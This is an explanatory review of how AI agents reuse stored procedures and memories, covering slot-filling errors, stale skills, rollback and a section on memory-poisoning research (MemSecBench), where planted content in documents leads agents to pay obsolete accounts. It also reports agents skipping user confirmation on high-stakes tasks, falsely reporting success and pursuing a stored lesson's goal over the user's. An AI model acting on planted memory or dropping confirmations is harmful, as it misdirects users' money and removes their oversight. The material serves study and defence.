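Zhao and colleagues tested whether EchoPath still finds the right procedure as its library grows. They began with 159 procedures and added up to 500 more from other real tasks. For each original task, they reworded common action phrases in the stored description and used the result as a request. EchoPath chose the right procedure every time, at every library size. Average search time rose from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

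This shows that unrelated procedures in the library don't keep EchoPath from finding the right one. But Zhao and colleagues derived every request in the test from the description of the right procedure, which was always in the library. EchoPath only had to rank that procedure first and never had to conclude that nothing fitted. In the earlier example, the test would cover the 300 familiar instructions and none of the other 700.

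EchoPath's scoring rule suggests that requests resembling a stored procedure but needing a different one would be harder to reject. The rule scores each procedure from 0 to 1 on the words it shares with the request, multiplies that score by 0.40, and adds up to 0.60 for checks such as whether the original run succeeded. A match requires a total of at least 0.75, so a procedure that passes every check needs a word score of only 0.375.

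Suppose the library contains "Delete the invoice template in Writer" and the user asks to "Duplicate the invoice template in Writer". Three of the four main words are the same, and so are two of the three pairs of neighbouring words. Each of EchoPath's four measures of word overlap would be about 0.67 or higher, far above the minimum needed for a match. If the library had no procedure for duplicating a template, the matcher would select the one that deletes it.

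EchoPath also ignores common function words when it compares descriptions. Many standard lists of such words include "on" and "off". If EchoPath's list does too, its matcher treats "Turn on notifications" and "Turn off notifications" as the same request.

One could test how a system handles near-misses by removing the right procedure from the library, leaving the most similar ones in place and counting how often the system replays nothing. The accidental test with SkillDroid's contacts had this form, as did the 54 requests in the AgentReuse data that had no reusable plan, although nobody chose those requests to be confusing.

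## How do values from an old task end up in a new one?

An assistant can replay the right procedure in the right app and still pay the wrong person. Suppose it records the task "Send 40 euros to Anna". It opens a payment app, taps Anna in a list of contacts, types 40 and taps "Send". A week later the user asks it to "Send 25 euros to Ben". The steps are the same, but the assistant has to change the recipient and the amount.

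The software can make a mistake when it saves the procedure, because it has to decide which values are slots. It can also make one when it reuses the procedure, because it has to find the new values in the instruction and put each one in the right place.

### Choosing the slots

This table shows how the choice of slots changes the second payment, if the software goes ahead with the replay:

| What the software saved | Result of "Send 25 euros to Ben" |
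|---|---|
| Slots for the recipient and the amount | 25 euros to Ben |
| A slot for the recipient, with the amount fixed | 40 euros to Ben |
| A slot for the amount, with the recipient fixed | 25 euros to Anna |
| No slots | Another 40 euros to Anna |

All three wrong payments are silent, because each has a valid amount and a real contact.

The software can also make the opposite mistake and turn a fixed value into a slot. Suppose the user always pays from a joint account, and the recording includes a tap on that account. If the account becomes a slot, the request "Send 25 euros to Ben" contains no value to fill it. The assistant then has to ask, guess or accept the app's default account.

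Checking the result of the recorded run can't reveal either mistake. The old values are correct for that run, so even a procedure with no slots would pass.

A single recording also gives little evidence about which values will change. SkillDroid and EchoPath both use a language model to identify these values. OpenAI advises users to name them before recording. This helps because the user knows, for example, that the joint account never changes, but users can also forget to mention a value.

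SkillDroid's text matching gives it some accidental protection against a missed slot. If it saves the amount as fixed, its text pattern becomes "Send 40 euros to {recipient}", which doesn't match "Send 25 euros to Ben". SkillDroid then falls back on sentence similarity, which would probably be very high for these two. The model that confirms the match might reject it because the amounts differ. If it accepts the match, the replay types 40 because there is no slot for the 25.

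Other values come from the screen and never appear in the instruction. If the user says "Pay Anna what I owe her", the assistant may look up the amount in an expenses app. If the procedure stores this amount as a fixed value, replaying it next month will pay the old amount. Taking the amount from the user's instruction won't work either, because the instruction doesn't include it.

*From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026) describes a memory system that separates these cases. For a route search, it stores the origin and destination as inputs needed at the start, and the driving time as a result the agent finds by following the procedure. It also uses the same slot wherever a value refers to the same thing. In the payment example, the recipient in the form and the recipient in the final check would share one slot, so the check couldn't look for Anna after a payment to Ben.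 The system completed 34.2% of tasks, against 29.1% for the best of the earlier memory systems it was compared with, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling values this way.

### Splitting an instruction in the wrong place

Even with the right slots, the software can fill them badly. SkillDroid turns each text pattern into a regular expression, a standard notation for searching text. Every slot becomes `(.+)`, a *capture group* that accepts one or more characters of any kind. The payment pattern becomes:

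`Send (.+) euros to (.+)`

For "Send 25 euros to Ben", the groups capture "25" and "Ben". But suppose the user types "Send 25 euros to Anna and 40 euros to Ben". By default, a group like this takes as much text as it can while still letting the rest of the pattern match. The first group therefore continues up to the last "euros to":

- Amount: "25 euros to Anna and 40"
- Recipient: "Ben"

If the payment app rejects letters in the amount field, the replay fails without sending any money. If the field drops everything except digits, the amount becomes 2540, and the replay sends Ben 2,540 euros.

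A messaging app doesn't restrict its input this way. With the pattern "Send {message} to {contact}", the instruction "Send happy birthday to Anna and congratulations to Ben" produces one message. Ben receives "happy birthday to Anna and congratulations", and Anna receives nothing.

Making the first group as short as possible would fix these examples but break others. "Send directions to the hotel to Anna" would become the message "directions" for a contact called "the hotel to Anna". For payments, a better fix is a group that accepts only digits for the amount. The recipient would then be "Anna and 40 euros to Ben", and the replay would stop because no such contact exists.

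SkillDroid gives every slot a type, but Chen and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the captured text fits that type. A matching pattern also needs no confirmation, so no model checks for a bad split before the replay starts.

For looser wording, such as "Ben needs 25 euros from me", SkillDroid has a model extract the values, as MobileGPT does when it fills slots. A model can handle far more variation than a fixed pattern, but it can also misread an instruction. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the extracted values were right.

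### The right value on the wrong row

SkillDroid can extract the right name and still select the wrong contact. To find a new recipient in a list, it puts the name into the stored description of the row and scores the rows on the screen against that description. It compares text by checking whether one string contains the other, so "Ben" can match a row labelled "Benjamin".

Rows in a contact list often have the same identifier, class and parent element. Apart from the names, Ben's row and Benjamin's may then differ only in position, and the recording contains Anna's position. If Benjamin's row is now where Anna's was, it scores 1.00 and Ben's scores 0.94 (assuming the recording has every feature except an accessibility description), so SkillDroid would pay Benjamin.

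No completed replay in the SkillDroid experiment made an error like this, and the checkers tested for the new values, such as the requested alarm time. But several of the 15 task types, such as switching on airplane mode, involve no name, time or text to get wrong. Two involve forms with several fields, and the agent completed only one of them, adding a calendar event, which it did correctly in all 13 attempts.

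### Replacing longer strings first

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, a system for tasks that run on a timer, such as checking the weather in Beijing every half hour and adding it to a log file. The agent uses commands and files instead of a screen. The instruction stays the same, so the slots are for things that change between runs: the current time or date, the output of an earlier step, and the existing contents of a file.

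A model performs the task once while the software records every command and its result. The software then looks for those results in the text the model wrote to the log and replaces any it finds with slots, from longest to shortest.

To see why the order matters, suppose step 1 returned "Beijing", step 2 returned "Beijing, sunny, 25C", and the model copied the second result into the log. A naive program might replace the shorter string first:

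| Order of replacement | Saved log entry | What a replay writes on a rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter string first | {result of step 1}, sunny, 25C | Beijing, sunny, 25C |
| Longer string first | {result of step 2} | Beijing, rain, 14C |

In the first row, the program breaks up the longer string before recognising it, so the city becomes a slot but the old weather becomes fixed text. Every later replay fetches the real weather but doesn't use it.

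Replacing the longest string first prevents this error only if the model copied the result exactly. If the model wrote "a warm, sunny day in Beijing", the software can't find the full result in the log entry, and "a warm, sunny day" stays as fixed text.

Chance matches can cause the opposite error. If one command returns 5 and the log entry contains "Station 5", the software may turn the station number into a slot. Dates are also a problem because the engine has variables for the current date and time but none for yesterday or tomorrow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the patterns for finding variables by hand, and suggest a language model could recognise more kinds of variables.

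### Identical steps can be wrong every time

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that they call Replay Determinism. For a stored procedure *S* that passes their checks and any two times *t*₁ and *t*₂:

$$|\text{Replay}(S,t_1)| = |\text{Replay}(S,t_2)| = |S.\text{steps}|$$

The theorem means that every replay has the same number of steps in the same order. The proof is that a stored procedure is a list without branches, so the software always goes through it from top to bottom, and only the values in the slots can differ.

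The theorem doesn't cover whether those values are right. For example, the procedure that logs old weather satisfies the theorem. It runs every half hour, or 1,440 times a month. The first entry is correct, and the other 1,439 repeat its weather.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use determinism to estimate reliability. If a model performs a task correctly with probability *p*, they calculate the chance that the original run and all *K* − 1 replays are correct as:

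$$P(\text{all } K \text{ correct}) = p \times 1^{K-1} = p$$

The 1 in this formula is correct only if replaying a correct run always gives a correct result, barring infrastructure failures. The paper's reasoning is that the model is the only source of randomness, and replay removes it. But a wrongly fixed value isn't a random error, so removing randomness doesn't prevent it. The formula would need another factor for the probability that the software chose every slot correctly and that the commands still return what the procedure needs.

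Their experiment has the same gap. They replayed one procedure 100 times and found that the number of steps, the tools and the names of the tools' inputs were identical every time. A replay that reused the old weather would also pass that test. The paper's title claims 99% success, but the experiments measure cost, speed, consistency and fallback, not how many replays produced the right output. Wang and colleagues do list the lack of output checks as a limitation.

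Determinism makes this kind of error easier to find. Anyone who compares the second log entry with the actual weather can see the problem, and a corrected procedure stays corrected. A model that makes occasional random mistakes is harder to test this way.

### Comparing the old instruction with the new one

DeltaReplay, the phone system by Bai and colleagues, doesn't choose slots when it saves a recording. It waits for the new instruction and compares it with the old one, so it has two examples to work from. It treats a recorded step as carrying an old value if the step does any of the following:

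- It gives an answer or declares the task complete.
- It types text that doesn't appear word for word in both instructions.
- It taps an element whose text contains a word or number found only in the old instruction, including numbers on date and time pickers.
- It taps a row in a list, and the content of that row isn't on the current screen.

The first rule exists because the answer to a question such as "How many meetings do I have today?" can change, and because an old recording can't show whether the new task is complete. The second rule also covers text that appears in neither instruction, such as a reply the model wrote during the original task.

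To find the new values, DeltaReplay lines up the two instructions word by word and pairs the parts that differ:

| Old instruction | Send | 40 | euros to | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New instruction** | **Send** | **25** | **euros to** | **Ben** |

It then types 25 where the recording has 40, and looks for an element labelled "Ben" instead of "Anna". If it can't line up the instructions, or if several elements have the new label, it leaves the step to the model. After the model completes the step, the replay can continue.

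Bai and colleagues tested this on 22 AndroidWorld tasks for which the system had a recording with different values. DeltaReplay completed 86.4% of them, while replaying the recordings unchanged completed 9.1%. Another model judged 20 of the steps where DeltaReplay had replaced a value and rated 19 correct. With so few steps, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, and no human checked the ratings.

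The old and new instructions in this test also came from the same templates, so their wording should have been easy to match. Users phrase their requests less consistently. For example, "Ben needs 25 euros from me" shares only the word "euros" with the old instruction.

The rules can fail when two values trade places. Suppose the old instruction is "Transfer 40 euros from savings to checking" and the new one is "Transfer 40 euros from checking to savings". Both contain the same words, so if the recorded steps tap "Savings" and then "Checking", none of the four rules marks either tap as carrying an old value. DeltaReplay would then move the money in the old direction. The model would still look at the last screen to decide whether the task was complete, but the transfer would already have gone through.

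### Why "tomorrow" is difficult

Word-by-word comparison also fails when the instruction only implies the value. If the old instruction is "Add a dentist appointment on 14 October" and the new one is "Add a dentist appointment tomorrow", DeltaReplay can pair "on 14 October" with "tomorrow". But the calendar has no button labelled "tomorrow", so DeltaReplay has to abstain and let the model choose the date.

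Abstaining is the safe result here because the 14 is still on the calendar, and tapping it would create an appointment on the wrong day without an error. Leaving the step to the model takes a few seconds, and the model can find today's date and work out the right day. It may still make a mistake, but it is working from the new instruction.

The problem is harder if both instructions say "tomorrow". Suppose the user made the recording on 13 October, so it contains a tap on 14, and repeats the instruction on 20 October. The number 14 appears in neither instruction, so the third rule, as Bai and colleagues state it, doesn't mark the tap as old. They say DeltaReplay leaves implied values such as "tomorrow" to the model, but they don't explain how the model would recognise one here. Their experiment didn't test this case either, because DeltaReplay had no earlier recording of AndroidWorld's task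 for adding an event tomorrow.

One solution is to store how the agent arrived at the date. A written skill can tell the model to choose the day after the current date, which is correct in any week. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings into written skills, has a related check: before saving a skill, the model must confirm that it has replaced values specific to the recording "without erasing the relationships that govern their use". The same check would help with a tip that should always be 10% of the bill.

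### EchoPath's list of changeable fields

EchoPath's list of changeable inputs limits the damage from a bad substitution. A model draws up the list from the typed and pasted text in the recording. At reuse, a model decides whether to run the procedure unchanged, change only the listed text, or reject it. In the payment example, the amount could be on the list because the agent typed it, but the recipient, Anna, couldn't be because the agent selected her with a tap. The model should therefore reject the procedure when the user wants to pay Ben.

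Zhao and colleagues tested whether the software enforces these limits. They took 50 stored procedures and wrote two artificial model responses for each. One changed only listed text and used a suitable kind of value, such as a new filename in place of an old one. The other changed a fixed part of the procedure. EchoPath applied all 50 permitted changes and rejected all 50 forbidden ones.

This is good evidence that a model can't use a replay to rewrite a save command or send the agent to a different menu. But because the responses were artificial, no model had to read an instruction and choose the new value. If the user asks to send 25 euros and the model enters 52, EchoPath will accept the change, since the amount is on the list. If the model wrongly decides to run the procedure as it is, there is no change to check, and the replay sends the stored 40 euros.

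In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran each task once to create a stored procedure, then ran the same task again at a different screen resolution. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, EchoPath completed 145 of the 159 repeated tasks. But the instructions hadn't changed, so the old values were still correct. EchoPath could have completed the tasks without replacing any of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether it replaces old values when a new task requires it.

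## What if the stored procedure is itself faulty, out of date or planted?

In the errors so far, the stored procedure was right for the task it came from, and the assistant applied it wrongly to another. A procedure can also be wrong for its own task. Suppose an assistant has saved the steps for paying the monthly electricity bill, and the user asks it to do exactly that:

- **Faulty from the start:** In the first run, the assistant tapped the top bill in a list, which happened to be the electricity bill. This month the gas bill is on top.
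- **Out of date:** The electricity company has changed its bank account. The replay pays the old account, which still accepts money.
- **Planted:** The account number came from a forged letter that the assistant read and saved.

Better matching wouldn't prevent any of these errors, because the assistant has chosen the procedure the user wanted.

### Mistakes in the first run

Even a prewritten checker like SkillDroid's would approve the lucky first run, because the assistant really did pay the electricity bill.

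Without such a checker, an assistant has to rely on a model's assessment of the run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks in *Always-On Agents*. They warn that an agent can misread a single run, save a false lesson from it and later retrieve that lesson as if it were established. One remedy they describe is to have several different agents do the task, have another model extract the lesson, and save it only if the agents agree.

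Agreement among agents helps against one model's misreading, but less against luck. If all the agents try the task in the same month, they all find the electricity bill on top, so a second run a month later would be a better test.

### How skills go out of date

A procedure can also stop working correctly without anyone changing it, because the apps, data formats and rules it depends on change. Researchers call this *skill drift*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that current systems rarely check for drift before it causes trouble.

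*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a system built for written programming skills. A model reads each skill and lists the external things the skill refers to, such as a web address, a software version or a login method. It marks whether the skill depends on each item or only mentions it. SkillGuard then checks the items the skill depends on against sources such as public lists of software versions.

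This distinction prevents false alarms. A simpler program that checked every address and version raised alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

Fan and colleagues also tried SkillGuard on 49 real skills, 22 of which had confirmed drift. It found 12 of the 22. It also flagged two skills labelled as up to date, but a later review found that both had drifted.

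Once SkillGuard has found the outdated assumption, a model can often fix the skill. Models repaired 78% of skills when told which assumption had failed, but 10% when told only that the skill was outdated. They repaired none of the three skills in which the login method had changed.

The drift rate in this sample may not apply to phone and desktop assistants, because programming skills contain many version numbers and addresses. Drift often causes an error message instead of a silent failure. But drift may be harder to detect in everyday tasks, since no public list shows an employer's current expense rules or a supplier's current bank account.

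### Why retiring failed procedures misses silent errors

Many systems wait for a procedure to fail before they replace it. SkillDroid, for example, records a new version after repeated failures.

*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to update a library of procedures that a model reads before it acts: adding every new run, adding only successful runs, and revising a stored procedure when a run that used it fails. Revising after failures worked best on simulated household tasks and travel planning.

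In these tests, Memp received a signal from the benchmark showing whether each run had succeeded. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Memp can't yet judge success without such a signal. They suggest using a model as the judge, but models often report success when a task has failed.

Without a reliable verdict, software may count every run that finishes without an error as a success. Its recorded success rate is then:

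$$\text{recorded success rate} = \text{share of correct runs} + \text{share of silent failures}$$

If the electricity company changes its account, every later payment may go to the wrong place while the recorded success rate stays at 100%.

Retiring procedures that stop with an error also leaves only the silent faults in the library. Suppose app updates break 20 of 100 stored procedures, so that 15 stop with an error and five finish with the wrong result. Retiring the 15 is an improvement, because it leaves only five broken procedures out of 85. But the user no longer sees any errors and may wrongly conclude that the library is sound.

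*SoK* suggests monitoring whether a skill's behavior changes. This could catch a replay that suddenly takes twice as many steps, but it would miss a payment to an old account, because the steps stay the same. The software would have to check the account itself. Ding and colleagues found almost no systems that re-validate a stored procedure when they reuse it.

### What one wrong record does

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a single wrong memory can do in programming agents that read stored records before planning an action. These records are facts and rules, not sequences of taps, but stored procedures rely on similar information.

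The experiment had 150 cases. In 125 the agent had to act, and in 25 it had to stop because acting would be wrong. Peng and colleagues ran each case with one important record correct, corrupted or removed, and kept everything else the same. They used three main measures:

- *Overall correctness* is the share of all 150 cases with the right outcome and no broken safety rule.
- *Act completion* is the same share for the 125 cases that required action.
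- *Unsafe action rate* is the share of all 150 cases in which the agent broke at least one safety rule.

| The one record | Overall correctness | Act completion | Unsafe action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

Corrupting the record reduced correct outcomes from 121 to 58. Removing the record raised them to only 68, because the agent still lacked information it needed.

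For example, a record might wrongly list a project as allowing agents to overwrite the shared history of its code. An agent that relies on this record may overwrite history it should have left alone. Without the record, the agent doesn't know what the project allows, so it may do nothing or guess. Removing records cut cases with unsafe actions from 64 to 14, but other failures rose from 28 to 68.

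Deleting a faulty procedure may do less harm than deleting a fact, since the assistant can work out the steps again from the screen. But if the procedure was for paying the electricity bill, the assistant still has to find the new account number.

StateWise tries to correct the record before the agent acts:

1. It temporarily changes or removes one record at a time and has the model plan again. If the planned action changes, the action depends on that record.
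2. It checks whether the important records are still true. It looks up facts in the current environment and asks the developer about preferences.
3. It saves any correction, along with the evidence for it.
4. The model makes a new plan, and a separate check decides whether the agent may carry it out.

StateWise reached 93.3% overall correctness with no unsafe actions when it started with the corrupted record. That is better than the ordinary agent did with a correct record, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra planning and checks. When the agent was simply told to refresh its information, it did so in 105 of 150 cases and reached only 42.0% overall correctness.

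The correction also helped with later tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, carrying over only the agent's memory between tasks. The agent correctly completed 1% of the second, third and fourth tasks with an uncorrected record, and 92.7% with StateWise.

These cases favoured StateWise because each had only one faulty record, and simulated developers answered its questions. But the problem also seems to occur in practice. In 100 real programming sessions, Peng and colleagues found 40 likely examples of an agent relying on old information despite evidence against it. A model did the initial search, so the count isn't a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

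### Planted memories

Some wrong memories come from an attacker. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an agent reads misleading content in a message, file, web page or add-on during ordinary work. The attacker can't edit the agent's memory directly, so the attack works only if the agent saves the content and uses it in a later task.

In one example, a supplier's document contains a planted payment instruction that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date. On 13 July, it uses the saved details to pay an invoice into an obsolete account.

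Chen and colleagues assigned each of their 310 cases to one of seven failure categories. The examples here are invented:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance or authority | An untrusted source overrides a better one. | A stranger's document overrides the company's payment rules. |
| Scope or condition | A rule loses the conditions that limited it. | The assistant applies one supplier's rule to every supplier. |
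| Temporal validity | The agent treats expired information as current. | It uses June's account number in July. |
| Semantic association | The agent connects a memory to the wrong person or task. | It pays one Anna using another Anna's account number. |
| Memory composition | Combining memories changes their meaning. | "Pay on Fridays, after approval" becomes "Pay on Fridays". |
| Action binding | A memory becomes part of an action without enough checking. | A remembered account number goes straight into the payment form. |
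| Persistence or update | A correction fails, or removes good memories too. | The user deletes an account number, but a copy survives in a summary. |

All of these failures can also happen without an attacker. For example, an honest supplier can send a temporary instruction, and the agent can forget the date.

Chen and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76.1%, adopted it in 53.7%, and completed the whole sequence, ending in a harmful result, in 50.3%.

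The largest drop came when the model had to decide whether to follow the recalled content. Mechanical replay doesn't include that decision, so it might be more vulnerable to a planted procedure, but MemSecBench didn't test this. Its figures also don't measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because every case began with the agent encountering the planted content.

Chen and colleagues then asked the agents to review their memories for security problems, without saying which memory was bad. When the planted content had entered memory, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time. But they kept all the required good memories only 62.5% of the time, and did both 56.1% of the time.

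The results depended heavily on how the parts worked together. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system (A-MEM), one agent program did both in 93.3% of cases and another in only 24.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that a memory system that worked well in one assistant will be easy to repair in another.

### Tracing what a bad memory influenced

Even after a successful deletion, the effects of a bad memory can remain in later summaries and decisions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a repair method called *dependency-guided rollback*. It starts once someone has identified the bad memory:

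1. The software uses the agent's log to map which memories and results each step relied on.
2. It traces everything that depended on the bad memory, directly or indirectly. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.
3. It keeps affected steps and memories that also have support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the bad memory, sets aside unsupported memories that repeat its false details, and selects the steps that need to be redone.
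5. It has the agent redo those steps in their original order and produce a new answer.

In one test, a customer-support agent had correctly saved that an order had a 30-day refund window. A later update changed this to 45 days, and the agent gave the user the wrong answer. The software found 21 affected memories and steps. It deleted the wrong summary, had the agent redo the update and the steps leading to the answer, and restored the 30-day figure. It kept four affected memories because they had independent support.

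The third step can be too lenient. If a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the bad memory.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with faults they had introduced on purpose. After each successful repair, they asked the last question again using the repaired memory:

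| Repair method | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Correct both times, out of 150 | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 29 | 4.1 |
| Erase all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 4.0 |
| Let a model choose what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback, redoing selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 5.7 |
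| Rollback, redoing nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 24.0 |

The number correct both times follows from the two percentages before it. By that measure, letting a model choose the repair did slightly better than selective rollback but needed more calls. Redoing nearly every step did best but used more than four times as many calls as selective rollback.

These results are for GPT-4o. Selective rollback produced 100 lasting repairs with a second model and 93 with a third, compared with 99 and 74 when a model chose what to repair.

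Selective rollback was least reliable for out-of-date memories. With GPT-4o, it corrected the answer in 32 of 34 such cases, but 25 of those answers were wrong again when the agent used the repaired memory. A correct answer right after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone.

The method also needs a detailed log and a prior diagnosis. After a silent failure, people may not know anything needs repair until, for example, the electricity company sends a reminder.

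### What a rollback can't undo

Rollback repairs the assistant's own memories and records. It can't take back a message someone has read or recover a file the assistant permanently deleted. A payment may be refundable, but the refund is a new transaction that may need the recipient's cooperation.

Redoing steps can cause more harm. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that returns to an earlier state may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made. The outside service treats this as a new request, so the agent might pay the same bill twice. To prevent this, the software has to record each completed outside action and reuse its result instead of repeating the action.

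Wang and colleagues therefore let their system repeat such actions only when the app can safely reset, repeat or compensate for them. Many everyday apps don't guarantee this. Research on undoing agents' mistakes is also limited. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any kind of rollback.

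## Is it safer to let the model read the old procedure and reason at every step?

Rollback can't undo a payment, so it is better to stop a wrong procedure before it acts. One way to try this is to have the model read the old procedure but still choose every action, as in Agent Workflow Memory and Codex's recorded skills.

### The case for reading

If a user asks to archive an email but the software retrieves the procedure for deleting one, a model that reads both the request and the procedure can tap "Archive" instead. It can catch an old amount or a wrong name in the same way.

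The desktop agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) learns from recorded demonstrations, but its prompt leaves out the recorded coordinates and clicks. The model gets a goal for each part of the task and has to find the buttons on the live screen.

Strong models seem able to ignore procedures that don't fit. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a library that contained no skill written for the task. Claude used a skill in only 16% of its runs and completed 38.4% of the tasks, 3 points more than with no library. Two weaker models, Kimi and Qwen, did slightly worse with the library than without it.

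The benefit can be large when the right skill is available. In *SkillCoach* (2026), suitable skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate from 18% to 88%. But most agents did worse when the library also contained similar skills that didn't apply.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that read their own past work. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the software found the most similar past tasks and put them into the prompt with the agent's old answers.

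All three agents started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for saving new examples:

| What the agent saved | Patient records: correct | Driving: correct | Network attacks: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
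| Runs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing. The best rule needed the known answer, which an everyday assistant doesn't have.

The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the old answer. This alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they kept the driving agent's retrieved tasks but replaced its old answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once. For agents that saved every run or only the runs a model approved, the gap between using corrected answers and using their own grew over time, as new mistakes entered the memory and became examples for later tasks.

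Most of these tests used GPT-4o mini. The trends were the same with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but all three models date from 2024.

Xiong and colleagues also describe "misaligned experience replay", in which the old task looks similar to the new one but the agent's answer doesn't resemble the old answer. Despite the name, this is almost the opposite of replaying the wrong procedure, because the agent seems to fall back on its own reasoning. They didn't test what happens when two similar requests have different aims.

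In *STRATA* (2026), an agent had to find a living thing in a simulated science lab. Its memory supplied a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Adding explicit warnings about opposite goals to the memory raised the average score across the benchmark from 78.7 to as much as 96.7, although the model still had to follow the warnings.

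An agent that reads the old procedure instead of replaying it can still reuse values from the old task. *G-Skill* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asked for a blue item. The agent, running on a small model, chose the wine-coloured one from the old task, though both colours were on the page.

Newer and larger models also misuse memories. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users told agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, and frontier agents with memories of those sessions later acted on high-stakes tasks without asking for confirmation. Bai and colleagues found that adding weakly related records to the prompt cut the success rate on phone tasks from 39.6% to 25.0%.

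Reading an old procedure can still help more often than it hurts. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents that looked up economic data, using 100 pairs of an old task and a related new one. The matched procedure improved results in 27 pairs and worsened them in 12. In some of the difficult cases, the two tasks asked for similar but different data, such as a share's closing price and its adjusted closing price.

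### Step-by-step records and written lessons

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues damaged what agents read, to see whether the agents were using it. (This is not the group that built EchoPath.) They tested four memory systems on nine benchmarks, with models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The memories were either full, step-by-step records of earlier runs or short written lessons drawn from those runs. Zhao and colleagues emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons in similar ways, and in one test replaced the text with meaningless symbols.

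Damaging the records usually caused a large drop in performance, while damaging the lessons made little difference, even in a system that stored only lessons. In that system, removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols had almost no effect and sometimes helped slightly. The pattern held for larger models. On some question-answering tasks, neither kind of memory mattered much, probably because the models already had enough knowledge to answer.

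Lessons could still do harm. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With two Qwen3 models, 61–87% of these failures were distractions, in which the agent pursued the lesson's goal instead of the user's. Gemini 2.5 Flash was distracted less often, but it also relied on outdated page layouts or assumed, without checking, that a step had worked.

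Written skills like the ones Codex drafts can contain both steps and general advice. If a model treats the two as these agents did, it will follow the steps closely, including any that are wrong for the new task, but a line such as "Only use this for invoices under 500 euros" may have little effect. Software that refuses larger invoices would be more reliable than that line.

But Zhao and colleagues tested lessons that models had written automatically, many of them vague. The large gains in *SkillCoach* suggest that models do use detailed skills. However, they don't use them consistently. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases with a skill. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

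### A planning model can't rescue a poor match

Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, combine reasoning with direct replay on Android phones. A model looks at the screen and plans up to five subtasks. For each one, it writes a goal and a precondition, which describes what the screen must show at the start. The software then looks for a stored subtask with a high score:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity of preconditions} \times \text{similarity of goals}$$

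If it finds one, it normally replays the stored actions directly. Otherwise a model works out the steps.

Multiplying the two similarities gives a high total only when both are high. Suppose the goal is "delete the selected file" and the stored subtask has the same goal, but began in a different folder with a different file selected. If the goal similarity is 1.0 and the precondition similarity is 0.4, the total is only 0.4.

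Mi and colleagues tested what happens without the precondition, using the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 41.0% |
| Memory matched by goal and precondition | 66.4% |
| Memory matched by goal only | 29.7% |

The 41.0% is the best of five rounds without memory, which averaged 39.2%. The 29.7% may be too low, because the separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks work out to about 34% overall. Even at 34%, poorly matched memory was worse than none. Most of the drop was on easy tasks, where success fell from 57.4% to 45.9%.

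This experiment partly tests direct replay, since the model didn't reason through the replayed steps. It did plan every subtask, but the planning wasn't enough to make up for bad matches.

Even the full system could finish a task quickly but get it wrong. In one case, an agent had to find the to-dos due on a certain date. The first time, it worked without memory and succeeded in 103 seconds. Two rounds later, it took every action from memory and finished in 34 seconds, but failed. Mi and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on a date from an earlier task.

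### Is the memory wrong, or did the agent misuse it?

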